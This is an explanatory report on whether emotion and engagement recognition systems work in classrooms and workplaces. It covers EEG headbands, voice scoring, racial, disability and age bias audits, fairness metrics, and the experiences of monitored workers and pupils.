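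EdSurge's *This company wants to gather student brainwave data to measure engagement* (2017) covers that version. When EdSurge asked for scientific evidence, BrainCo pointed to a meta-analysis on treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with neurofeedback, training in which people try to change their own brain signals. Even if that treatment worked, this would not show that the headband could measure a healthy pupil's attention in a lesson. BrainCo also declined to let EdSurge try the headband.

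Theodore Zanto, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told EdSurge that muscle movement can distort EEG recordings. He also said he had seen no data showing that EEG could tell whether someone was attending to the teacher, a phone or a daydream. Better electrodes would not solve this more basic problem, because a pupil absorbed in a daydream could still get a high score.

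Research on EEG in classrooms has since made some progress. *Exploring Neural Evidence of Attention in Classroom Environments* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies covering 255 people. In one, high school students whose brain signals more closely matched their classmates' were also more engaged. A follow-up found no significant link between this synchrony and how much of the lesson students remembered, but a larger study with better equipment found that one form of synchrony predicted test results. These studies measured how closely a student follows the group, so they don't validate a headband that scores each pupil separately. The review also reports contradictory results, small samples and a lack of verification across the field.

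BrainCo has continued to sell to schools. Hunterbrook's 2025 investigation, *BrainCo*, found a contract, awarded four years after the controversy, to supply headbands for children with special needs in Ningxia, in northern China. A former executive told Hunterbrook that the idea of picking up meaningful brainwaves this way was "pseudoscience-y". BrainCo said the investigation contained false information and misrepresented its work. Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, which it says held no positions related to the article. A published comparison of the headband's scores with pupils' own reports would be more informative than the executive's opinion.

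### Voice scoring in call centres

Call-centre software often has only the agent's voice to analyse, and agents are expected to sound pleasant. An agent who triggers MetLife's coffee-cup prompt may be speaking slowly and quietly because she is exhausted, has a cold or is talking to a caller whose husband has just died.

Whether the software works depends on what the employer claims it does. It might predict how an agent sounds to customers better than how she feels, as speech models trained on listeners' labels tend to do. Predicting how she sounds may be enough for coaching, but to conclude that she is tired or lacks empathy, the employer needs evidence that the software can predict how she feels.

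The California Assembly committee called it an open question whether such tools work. A vendor could test this by running the software on agents and call centres outside its training data, asking the agents how tired they were, and publishing how often the coffee-cup prompt appeared for those who felt fine. Higher customer ratings would not be enough to show that the tools work, because agents can learn to talk faster to avoid the prompt.

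### What a second signal adds

If each signal is unreliable alone, combining several might help. A system can use the voice when a hand covers the face, and a movement sensor might show that a fast pulse came from climbing stairs. *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems* (D'Mello and Kory, 2015) examined 90 systems that combined signals and compared each one's accuracy with that of the best single signal in the same study. Most of the systems used the face and voice. Combining signals improved accuracy by 9.83% on average, but a few large gains raised the average, and the median improvement was 6.60%.

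Combining signals improved accuracy by an average of 12.7% for acted emotions, 8.19% for emotions that researchers had induced, for example with film clips, and 4.59% for natural ones. These are relative improvements, so a system that was 60% accurate with one signal would reach about 68% on acted emotions but only 63% on natural ones. An actor told to look and sound angry usually does both, whereas an angry employee may do neither. The figures may be too high, because D'Mello and Kory counted only the best method of combination from each study, and half the systems used data from 12 people or fewer.

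More recent results are no more encouraging for wearables. In EduGage, combining four heart signals from different parts of the body distinguished low from high difficulty with 65% accuracy, compared with 74% for the chest strap alone. Leng and colleagues tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the 11 streams, and the best on that measure, which used five streams, also reached 74%.

Kwon and colleagues found that adding a signal can make a model perform worse. Movement data raised their simple model's score on new people within each dataset, for example from 0.876 to 0.898 on WESAD. But when they trained the model on two datasets and tested it on the third, adding movement data lowered the score every time, for example from 0.890 to 0.836 on WESAD and from 0.541 to 0.519 on the nurses' data. People moved more under stress in WESAD but not in Stress-Predict, so the patterns the model learned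 from movement in one setting did not hold in another.

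## Which groups of people do the systems misread most?

The best evidence concerns race. In audits of two commercial products and two research models, the software tended to give Black people negative labels such as anger, even when they were smiling. The newer audit found the same pattern for several other non-white groups. Three newer general-purpose models showed no significant racial gap on clear, posed faces. The software may misread disabled people and children even more often, but few researchers have tested it on them, so nobody can rank the groups with confidence.

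### Anger and contempt in basketball portraits

The best-known audit, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), compared how two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored Black and white professional basketball players. It used 400 official portraits from the 2016–17 season. The players were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes and looked at the camera.

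Rhue's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, compares two systems' scores for Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but it rated Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry. Microsoft's product rated Hayward 98% happy and Collison 93% happy, and it detected a little contempt in Collison and none in Hayward.

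On average, Face++ gave Black players twice the anger score of white players, and Microsoft's product gave them three times the contempt score. Such ratios can look dramatic when most of the scores are close to zero. When Rhue compared players with similar smiles, Face++ still scored Black players as angrier, however much they smiled. Microsoft's product scored them as more contemptuous only when the expression was ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smile widened.

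The results are weak evidence about current software, but they help narrow down the cause. The photos were professional portraits, so bad lighting is an unlikely explanation. The study also matched players by their smiles, so the Black players probably hadn't smiled less, although the smile scores came from software too and could have been wrong.

### Two groups of 1,000

Rhue compared average scores, which don't show how many people a system would wrongly flag. Suppose an employer uses software to look for anger in two groups of 1,000 workers. In each group 50 people are angry, and the software correctly flags 80% of them. It wrongly flags 10% of the other workers in group A (95 people) and 20% in group B (190 people).

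| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry workers flagged | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Other workers flagged | 95 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 230 |
| Precision | 30% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 80% |

A calm worker in group B is twice as likely as one in group A to face an unjustified conversation with a manager. The vendor could still report an overall accuracy of 85%, and an auditor who compared only sensitivity would find no bias.

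Researchers often summarise such gaps with two ratios, where 1 means equal treatment. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest rate of flags in any group divided by the highest, which here is 13.5% divided by 23%, or 0.59. The equalised odds ratio is the lower of two such ratios, one for sensitivity and one for the false alarm rate. Here those are 1 and 0.5, so the equalised odds ratio is 0.5.

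### Four causes of population bias

At least four problems could produce a gap like this, and they need different remedies.

| Cause | How a researcher could isolate it |
|---|---|
| Too few people from the group in the training data | Add more of them and change nothing else |
| Raters who read the same face differently depending on the group | Compare the labels on faces with the same action units |
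| Real differences in how groups express a feeling | Compare faces with people's own reports, group by group |
| Poorer images of some groups | Change the lighting or camera and keep the face the same |

White faces make up most of the training data. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (Fan, Xiao and Washington, 2023) estimated that 67% of the training faces in AffectNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures from the internet, were European-American. About 7% were African-American and under 2% South Asian.

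Fan and colleagues then tested how much this matters by repeatedly training the same kind of network, varying one racial group's share of the training data while keeping the other groups equal in size. In CAFE, a small collection of children posing emotions, the F1 score for the varied group rose by 27.2 percentage points on average as the group approached an equal share. The demographic parity ratio rose by 15.7 points, but the equalised odds ratio showed no consistent trend. Part of the improvement may come just from having more training data, because each group had only about five children, and adding five to the other twenty makes the training set a quarter larger.

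When the researchers used AffectNet, with 3,500 faces from each of the other groups, balancing the training set made no visible difference. The F1 score stayed at around 55% whichever group's number of faces they varied, and both fairness ratios stayed flat or drifted down. A shortage of faces from one group therefore seems to matter most when the training set is tiny, which is rarely the case for commercial software.

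Biased raters could explain why more pictures didn't help, since the extra pictures come with the same biased labels. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) cites research finding that people in schools are more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. This bias is harder to find in training labels, where a shortage of faces from some groups can hide it. Fan and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Chen and Joo, who found no systematic racial bias in labels and attributed this to the uneven mix of races in the data. Khan and Stinson ran into the same obstacle, since only 4% of the training pictures they sampled showed people with the darkest skin, too few to test whether raters had treated them differently.

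Raters' culture matters as well as their view of race. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023), a review of 43 articles, reports a concern that white Westerners often label the data for software that companies sell internationally.

Groups can also differ in how their faces show emotion, as the cross-cultural studies found. If people in one office tend to smile politely when they are annoyed, software will misread their annoyance as happiness more often. Neither more pictures nor fairer raters would correct this. To detect it, researchers need to ask people in each group what they felt, which audits of face software seldom do.

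Poor images are the easiest cause to demonstrate. *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* (Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues, 2025) tested two emotion models, HSEmotion and EMONET, in three learning environments. Camera angle, lighting, resolution and skin tone all had statistically significant effects on accuracy, though such effects can be small. The causes can also combine. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on grouping the faces in long videos, notes that dim scenes can make it harder for software to measure the features of darker-skinned faces. A pupil with dark skin at the back of a badly lit classroom could therefore get worse readings than a white pupil in the next seat, even from a network trained on balanced data.

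Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and appearance*, an Australian law firm's summary of research on bias, describes a study that used 18,000 computer-generated variations of Asian, Black and white faces. The researchers could change one thing at a time, such as the light behind a face or its expression, from neutral to a broad smile. This method can isolate the effects of lighting and skin colour, but it can't show whether real groups express their feelings differently.

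The network's design can add to these errors. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) cites one study in which networks gave less attention to darker-skinned faces, and another that argued stereotyped results persist even with balanced data.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Khan and Stinson tested two research models that had scored well on standard benchmarks, one trained on AffectNet and the other on a similar collection called RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace, a large set of photographs in which observers labelled each person's race, and sampled 2,650 of the results. They picked out the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous and checked whether each was smiling or neutral. They counted a face as smiling if it had raised lip corners and parted lips, and as neutral if it showed no visible muscle movement.

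| Race, as judged by observers | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, and it is the upper limit on how often the negative labels could have been right, even as descriptions of the face. That limit is 44% for white people and 16% for Black people. The excess of neutral faces was statistically significant for every non-white group, including Middle Eastern people, but the excess of smiling faces was not significant for Latino or Middle Eastern people.

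These percentages depend on how many people in each group were actually smiling or neutral, but Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce equal percentages for all groups. If the white people in FairFace smiled less often, some of the gap would come from the photographs. Only a large difference in the photographs could explain the whole gap, though, and Rhue found a similar pattern with different software and pictures.

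In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini and colleagues compared four datasets and seven models. Race was the most notable source of demographic bias in the data, and AffectNet was the most biased dataset overall. The least biased models were ResNet and XceptionNet, two older designs. The newer ViT and CLIP were the most biased, although they were often at least as accurate. In an October 2025 version of the paper, ViT and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini were the most accurate and the most biased.

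A school that buys the most accurate product could therefore end up with one of the least fair. But the fairness measures may exaggerate this problem. One of the four criteria is whether a model's predictions are independent of demographic group. If women smile more often than men in the test pictures, a model that recognises every smile will do worse on that criterion than one that guesses at random.

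Other tests of general-purpose models found no racial gap. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 pictures of 43 actors posing emotions. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actors' sex or race. But with only 43 actors, each racial group was small, so the test could have missed a moderate gap. Posed faces are also the least ambiguous kind, and in Rhue's study the gap in Microsoft's scores appeared only on ambiguous faces.

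*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) used a harder task, choosing the word that best describes a pair of eyes. GPT-4o scored 90% on the standard test and 83% on a multiracial version. Most of the drop probably came from harder questions rather than from the race of the people pictured, because the two versions use different pictures and GPT-4o's lead over people was only slightly smaller on the multiracial one.

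The models in these tests are no longer the strongest, so the results may not hold for their successors. Vision-language models also show bias when they judge personality rather than emotion. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked five of them whether various personality traits applied to people in photographs. The models tended to link negative traits to darker skin and positive traits to lighter skin. They also tended to assign more negative traits to men than to women, and relatively few to people in their twenties. This result should concern an employer who ranks video interviews by personality more than a score on posed emotions would.

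Some of the evidence on sex bias comes from tests that use text instead of faces. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-5 and other language models written descriptions of people, changed only the person's gender, and asked what the person felt. It reports that the models reproduce gender biases found in people. Lighting and facial movement can't explain this, so the models must have learned it from text. *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI*, from Friedrich Schiller University Jena, tested models that read faces. It reports that women's faces produced a stronger signal for "happy" and that the models gave "disgust" too little weight for men.

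Vendors' own test sets are often too narrow to reveal which groups a system misreads. FaceReader's vendor has published accuracy figures of 98.7% and 97.2% on two sets of posed pictures, one of 30 white Polish actors and the other of 22 Dutch-born models. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) confirmed the figures in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*. But FaceReader did worse than random guessing on CREMA-D, a set of videos of 91 actors chosen for a mix of ages and ethnicities. Ethnicity may have little to do with that, since the expressions in CREMA-D are also weaker and the picture quality is lower. Still, a buyer in Lagos or Manila can't judge from the two high scores how well the product would work there.

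### Masks, sunglasses and headscarves

Face coverings affect some groups far more than others, because some people wear them for religious or medical reasons. Victoria University of Wellington's *When faces are partially covered* (2021) describes an experiment in which software recognised posed emotions on uncovered faces 98% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Masks and sunglasses caused problems for both, but the software was more likely to make mistakes that no person would make.

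There is little direct evidence on headscarves. Most leave the brows, eyes and mouth visible, so they should interfere less than a mask. But they cover the hairline and the edge of the jaw, which some software may use to find or align the face, and they can cast a shadow on the forehead. A face veil also hides the mouth. If clothing stops a system from detecting a pupil's face, and the system treats a missing face as a sign of disengagement, it would penalise her for what she wears.

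### Disabled pupils and workers

People with facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles that often affects one side, have the most obvious problem. The Jena researchers tested current models on patients and healthy people, and found that facial symmetry skewed the results. In Ekman's scheme, raising one corner of the lips is the sign of contempt, which is also one of AffectNet's eight categories. A receptionist who can smile with only half her face could therefore be scored as contemptuous each time she greets a guest.

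There are good theoretical reasons to expect these systems to misread autistic people, but this is mostly untested. *Smile ≠ Happy*, an audit plan by Kefali, Ali and Woreta, explains that some autistic people show less on their faces, make less eye contact or use expressions that others find unusual. Software trained on non-autistic people's faces may misread them as bored or sad. Engagement detectors that rely on gaze can also mistake listening for inattention, because some autistic pupils listen better when they look away from the speaker.

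Similar errors are likely with other disabilities. Parkinson's disease can make a face almost still, so a worker who is enjoying a meeting may look indifferent. In American Sign Language, signers lower their brows to ask questions such as "who?" and "why?", which software could classify as anger. Software that tracks gaze may mark a blind pupil as inattentive for not looking at the board. Voice software may treat a stammer as hesitation.

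Overall accuracy figures would hide all these errors because each group is small. If 30 of 1,000 pupils are autistic and a system reads 85% of the other pupils correctly but only half of the autistic ones, its overall accuracy is still 84%. Katirai's review found that developers have made some effort to correct gender and racial bias, but the data still lack diversity in age, disability and nationality.

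### Children and older people

Most emotion models are trained on adult faces, which Ashwin and colleagues give as one reason to expect lower accuracy in classrooms. The CAFE dataset contained 1,178 images of children after Fan and colleagues removed unsuitable pictures, compared with more than 259,000 training images in AffectNet.

Engagement detectors have the same gap. Abedi, Safa and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN*, cite a review of 31 datasets recorded during online learning. Thirty came from young, healthy adult students and the other from healthy students aged 20 to 60. A primary school that uses a detector built on such data is applying it to an age group the data doesn't include.

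Age also affects the emotion labels that faces receive. A seven-year-old who wriggles while working out a sum may be concentrating as hard as a student who sits still, but raters used to university students might mark her as distracted. Hosseini and colleagues cite one analysis in which age and gender influenced these labels more than other factors did.

Abedi and colleagues built the OPEN dataset to fill the gap in data on older people. It covers 11 heart patients, with an average age of 66.5, who attended weekly online health classes for six weeks. Ten of the 11 were white. Three trained annotators watched more than 35 hours of video and marked each moment when a patient's state changed.

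The best model was 81% accurate at telling engaged from disengaged clips when the training and test data included clips of the same patients. On patients it had not seen, it was 64% accurate, and the best of the other models reached 67%. Always answering "engaged" would be 58% accurate. Doubling the video frame rate slightly improved results for patients in the training data but lowered them for new ones, so the extra detail seems to have helped the model learn individual habits.

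The model was 92% accurate on new patients when it sorted clips by emotion into bored, calm, confused or motivated. But 94% of the clips were labelled calm, so a program that labelled every clip calm would have been more accurate.

OPEN shows that filming the right age group isn't enough. What a model learned from ten of the 11 patients often failed on the eleventh, and 11 people can't represent older learners in general. Because Abedi and colleagues trained and tested their models on these patients, OPEN doesn't measure how badly a detector trained on students would misread older people.

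### Pupils' logs have the same problem

Software that doesn't analyse faces can also work better for some groups than others. In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) built models that estimated learning states from the actions of urban, suburban and rural pupils in a maths program. They found that models trained on one group did not carry over well to the others. Training on all three groups together helped, but the combined models still worked better for urban and suburban pupils than for rural ones.

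The models had only the logs, so skin tone, lighting and facial expression can't explain that result. The groups may have used the program differently when they were in the same emotional state. For example, confused pupils in one school might ask for hints straight away, while those in another try several answers first because their teacher discourages hints. A model trained in the first school would then miss confusion in the second.

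Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found a smaller problem in a later and much larger study, which used a full year of logs from 69,174 students on an online maths platform. They grouped the students by how they used the platform and by demographic features. Models trained on one group did about as well on the others, and a separate model for each group did only slightly better than a general one. The groups were not the same as in the earlier study, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that population bias in logs is avoidable in some programs, but that a school can't assume its own program is one of them.

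### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most common proposal is to balance the training data across groups. Experiments by Fan and colleagues support this for small training sets, and it is a sensible minimum for groups that are almost absent from the data, such as children and people with facial palsy. But balancing doesn't correct biased labels or help a pupil whose expressions differ from those of others in her group. "Disabled" is also too broad a category to balance, because the facial movements of someone with Parkinson's disease have little in common with those of someone who signs.

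Relabelling is meant to reduce bias that comes from the raters. A developer can recruit raters from many backgrounds, or check their labels against action units to find faces that the raters treated differently. Khan and Stinson think a diverse team of raters would be ideal but very difficult to arrange for the number of pictures that training requires. Even with fairer raters, the developer still has to decide what a face means when, for example, Japanese and American raters disagree about a smile.

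Group-wise testing means reporting sensitivity, false alarms and precision separately for each group. It would expose the gap in the example of 1,000 workers, and a school or employer could demand it before signing a contract. But it requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Researchers often use software to estimate race, and this software is also more accurate for some groups than for others. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that the FairFace classifier identifies race correctly for 93.7% of white faces but only 75.4% of non-white ones, and that it puts 60% of people in the right age group. By mixing the groups together, such mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. If a quarter of the people counted in group B really belonged to group A, group B's false-alarm rate would appear to be 17.5% instead of 20%.

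Differences in error rates are also hard to detect in small groups. If a system wrongly flags 10% of calm people in group A and 20% in group B, an auditor who tests 20 calm people from each group would expect two false alarms in group A and four in group B, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A school is unlikely to have enough pupils with any one disability for a more reliable test.

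Even a perfect test doesn't settle what counts as fair. Suppose a vendor lowers group B's false-alarm rate to 10%, the same as group A's, but 100 people are angry in group B and only 50 in group A. Precision would then be 47% in group B and 30% in group A, although the software's error rates are the same for both. When base rates differ, an imperfect system usually can't equalise both error rates and precision across groups. The vendor could set a stricter threshold for the group with more false alarms, but the software would then miss more of that group's angry people. Katirai also notes that the United States restricts active corrections for racial bias.

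Personal calibration compares each person with their own usual behaviour instead of relying on group categories. It looks most promising for people whose resting face differs from the average, since software could learn that one receptionist's lopsided smile is normal for her. The difference between 81% and 64% in OPEN suggests the possible gain but probably overstates it, because clips from the same session could appear in both the training and the test data.

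Calibration needs regular self-reports, which are hardest to get from the people who would benefit most, such as young children and people who struggle to put feelings into words. A worker might also have to disclose a disability to explain why the software needs adjusting. If her face shows very little of what she feels, the software has little to calibrate with.

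## What happens to the pupils and workers who are monitored?

Suppose that 3 of the 30 pupils in a class are disengaged, and a camera system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity checks each pupil once. On average, it flags 2.4 of the 3 disengaged pupils and 5.4 of the 27 attentive ones, so its precision is 2.4 / 7.8, or about 31%. If the teacher spends a minute with each flagged pupil, attentive pupils get an average of 5.4 of the 7.8 minutes.

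The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A teacher who glances at the pupil's worksheet can see the mistake and move on. A low weekly score on a parent's phone, like those from Hanwang's system, is harder to correct because the parent wasn't in the room.

### When averaging helps

A vendor could reply that nobody should act on a single reading. Suppose the system checks the class ten times during the lesson and alerts the teacher only to pupils it flags in at least six checks, and the same three pupils are disengaged throughout.

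| | Disengaged pupils flagged | Attentive pupils flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2.4 of 3 | 5.4 of 27 | 31% |
| Ten checks, each error unrelated to the last | 2.9 of 3 | 0.2 of 27 | 94% |
| Ten checks, the same pupils misread every time | 2.4 of 3 | 5.4 of 27 | 31% |

Averaging works well when errors have temporary causes, such as a classmate walking in front of the camera, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a pupil's lasting traits or habits. A pupil who always lowers her brow to concentrate, or looks away to listen, will get the same wrong result every time, and her teacher may trust it more because it rests on more data. Real classrooms presumably produce both kinds of error, but errors that affect certain groups more heavily tend to repeat.

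Averaging over the whole class can also help. If *d* of the 30 pupils are disengaged, the expected number of flags is 0.8*d* + 0.2(30 − *d*), or 6 + 0.6*d*. On average, a fully attentive class produces six flags and a half-disengaged class produces 15. A school that knows the error rates can therefore estimate how many pupils are disengaged by subtracting 6 from the number of flags and dividing by 0.6. An estimate from a single check would typically be off by three or four pupils by chance, but averaging several checks would reduce this if the errors were unrelated.

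The estimate also depends on the error rates staying the same. If poor light raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to 30%, a fully attentive class would produce nine flags, and the school would conclude that five pupils were disengaged, however many times it repeated the check in the same light.

Lisa Feldman Barrett similarly told Scientific American that readings pooled from many people will generally be more accurate, because being slightly better than random becomes meaningful in a large group, while judging individuals is more treacherous. So a school has a better case for using the software to compare two versions of a lesson, with similar pupils in the same room, than for using it to single out a pupil.

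### What monitored workers describe

The effect on people depends only partly on accuracy, because someone can object to a correct reading too. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six of them (three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate) said their employers already used software to infer how they felt. The interviewers asked the other nine to imagine that their employers had added emotion recognition to the monitoring they already knew about.

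Privacy was the main concern. Several participants compared their emotions to medical information, and some thought their feelings were irrelevant if they did the job. One teacher didn't want her employer to know even that she was happy. A social worker said she didn't mind staff surveys about feelings, because she could choose whether and how to answer.

Roemmich and colleagues also describe how monitoring adds to emotional labour, a term the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined in 1983 for managing one's feelings to show the emotion a job requires, as when a flight attendant stays cheerful with a rude passenger. One of the customer service representatives said that being monitored "drains the snot out of" her, and that the software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not "perky enough".

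The teacher who was already being monitored taught remotely, and her employer used readings of her face and voice to judge her performance. She lowered her voice and controlled her expression to keep the software from detecting stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. She said the employer used the readings to coach teachers on how to feel about their lesson plans, and warned that those who didn't express themselves "the right way" might not be rehired.

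One monitored worker performed emotions partly to satisfy her employer and partly to keep her real feelings private. Such performances make the readings less useful, because an employer looking for overworked staff will tend to miss those who hide their overwork best, and the threat of losing a job gives everyone a reason to hide it.

Only one monitored worker recalled being asked for consent, and it offered him little protection. His call centre wanted to track employees' emotions by webcam. He said that everyone had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs, and that a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. He also described a performance review in which the data suggested that another colleague was dissatisfied, and managers then began to doubt whether that person could do the job.

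The healthcare aide's most serious story was about a colleague who hadn't told her employer she was pregnant. The software reported negative emotions in the colleague, and when managers raised the readings and her lack of warmth with patients, she felt forced to disclose the pregnancy. They told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The readings seem to have been right, so more accurate software would not have helped her.

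These interviews show how such harms can arise, but not how common they are. The six monitored workers identified themselves as monitored in a screening survey, so some may have been mistaken about what their employer's software did. The stories about colleagues are second-hand. Most of the six dealt with the public, so the effects may differ in other kinds of work. Tech Brew reports that emotional surveillance is now reaching more white-collar jobs.

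### What people expect from it

A survey can reach more people, but most of them have to imagine being monitored. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 American adults. A sample matched to the US population by age, sex and race supplied 289 of them. The other 106 were people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, or people who had experienced mental illness. Participants first rated 28 scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions for a purpose that sounded helpful, such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described any benefits and risks they saw for themselves.

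Even after reading those scenarios, 32% saw no benefit. The most common benefit was that employers might notice health problems and offer support (30.6%), followed by earlier diagnosis (15.9%), better management of their work (15.4%) and safety (10.9%). Concerns included loss of privacy (50.9%), wrong inferences (36%) and unjust decisions about matters such as dismissal or promotion (33.4%).

Some participants expected the monitoring to cause the problems it is meant to solve. One wrote that knowing about the analysis would harm their mental health. A disabled participant expected to spend a "massive amount of energy" acting in ways others consider normal, even when alone in an office, and so to get less work done. In total, 7.6% said they would change how they behaved or felt, and 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting. These percentages count only people who raised the subject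 unprompted, so they probably understate how many would change their behaviour if an employer introduced such a system.

People's views of monitoring depend partly on its purpose. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi analysed people's ratings of the scenarios from the same research, using a representative sample of 300 and a second sample of 385 people from minority groups. Judgments were mostly unfavourable, but milder when the employer wanted to improve safety or support the mental health of a whole group. Participants judged medical diagnosis by an employer more harshly. People in the minority sample were more worried about privacy than the general sample, but more positive about uses that might get them support or care. These results are consistent with the written answers but don't independently confirm them, because the two papers share a survey.

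Job applicants have similar complaints. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Nazanin Andalibi, a co-author of all these studies, describes interviews with 14 American job seekers who had been through hiring interviews that used emotion recognition, such as recorded video interviews. They worried about inaccurate and discriminatory readings, and about having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. The only thing they liked was recording their answers from home at a convenient time, which doesn't require emotion recognition.

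Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan produced most of this research, and she argues for regulation, so it is worth looking for confirmation elsewhere. The best comes from a much larger poll.

### Public opinion

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults from December 2022. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses and weights the answers to represent the adult population. The table shows how many people favoured or opposed various uses of AI or face recognition by employers. Most of those who did neither were unsure.

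| Use by employers | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing workers' facial expressions | 9% | 70% |
| Tracking breaks with face recognition | 25% | 52% |
| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 31% | 39% |
| Analysing how shop workers deal with customers | 34% | 37% |
| Monitoring driving on work trips | 43% | 34% |
| Recording attendance with face recognition | 45% | 35% |

Americans object to some kinds of monitoring more than others. A plurality accepted face recognition for attendance, but nearly eight times as many people opposed expression analysis as favoured it. The question about expressions didn't mention emotions or voice analysis, so the answers don't show how people feel about software that coaches call-centre staff. Opinion was split almost evenly on the closest question, which was about shop workers and customers.

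Rainie and colleagues found that 81% of respondents thought workers would feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to collect and analyse information on how people do their jobs. They also found that 66% would not want to apply for a job if the employer used AI to help make hiring decisions. But 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Some of the support for these systems comes from distrust of human managers, and employers can't dismiss that distrust just because the software is also biased.

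Most people also doubt the technology. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace*, a chapter on the same poll, 73% said that employers' face recognition would definitely or probably misinterpret workers' expressions. People in paid work opposed expression analysis more than people who weren't working. But only 14% had heard a lot about face recognition at work, and the poll is four years old, so opinion may have shifted as people have become more used to AI.

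A newer survey of nearly 600 people in the United States, by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, suggests that the discomfort has lasted (UMSI News, *Feeling unheard*, 2025). Average comfort with emotion recognition was low in all 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, education and children's toys. Health care had the highest average. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, but not with the use of emotion recognition in job interviews or public spaces.

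### Pupils under observation

Members of the public, not pupils, gave education its low rating in that survey. Children may see monitoring differently, and they have even less power than employees to refuse it. The protests over BrainCo's headbands in Jinhua show that a school's decision can provoke strong public opposition, though they are a poor measure of what most parents think.

Pupils have the same reason as workers to perform for the system. Under one like Hangzhou No. 11's, they could sit up without listening, and the school might record improved engagement when only their posture had changed.

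Some direct evidence on changed behaviour comes from GazeTutor, a computer tutor for biology that used an eye tracker to detect when learners had stopped looking at the important parts of the screen. It then told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of tutors that respond to learners' emotions, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues report that the messages brought learners' eyes back. The effect weakened over time but didn't disappear. The learners did not report feeling more motivated or engaged.

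### Tutors that respond to emotions

The best evidence that reading emotions can benefit the person being monitored comes from experiments with tutoring software that responds to learners' emotions. This software gives the learner immediate help and doesn't need to report anything to a teacher or parent.

| System | Learners | What it responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | 84 | Boredom, confusion and frustration | Helped learners who knew little about the subject, in the second session |
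| GazeTutor | 48 | Looking away from important content | Higher scores on questions that required deep reasoning |
| UNC-ITSPOKE | 72 | Uncertainty in spoken answers | Slightly more learning, but not statistically significant |
| Affective Learning Companion | 61 children aged 11 to 13 | Face, posture, skin conductance and pressure on the mouse | No overall effect on perseverance, frustration or motivation |

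Affective AutoTutor is a version of the conversational tutor used in much of the research on confusion. It inferred learners' states from the conversation, their body movements and their faces, then responded with encouragement. If a learner seemed confused, for example, it might tell her that the material was confusing and that she would understand it if she kept going. An animated tutor delivered the message with a matching expression and tone of voice.

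Researchers randomly assigned the 84 learners to the emotional version or the ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. In the first session, learners who already knew a lot did worse with the emotional version. In the second, learners with little prior knowledge learned more from it. Those who used the emotional version also did better on later tests that required them to apply what they had learned to new problems.

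The tutor did this even though its detector identified the right state only about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing among its four options. A mistaken "keep going" does a learner very little harm, so errors that would be unacceptable in a report to parents can be acceptable in a tutor. The comparison was also demanding, because the ordinary AutoTutor, which didn't detect emotions, had already raised learning by about 0.8 standard deviations on average in earlier experiments.

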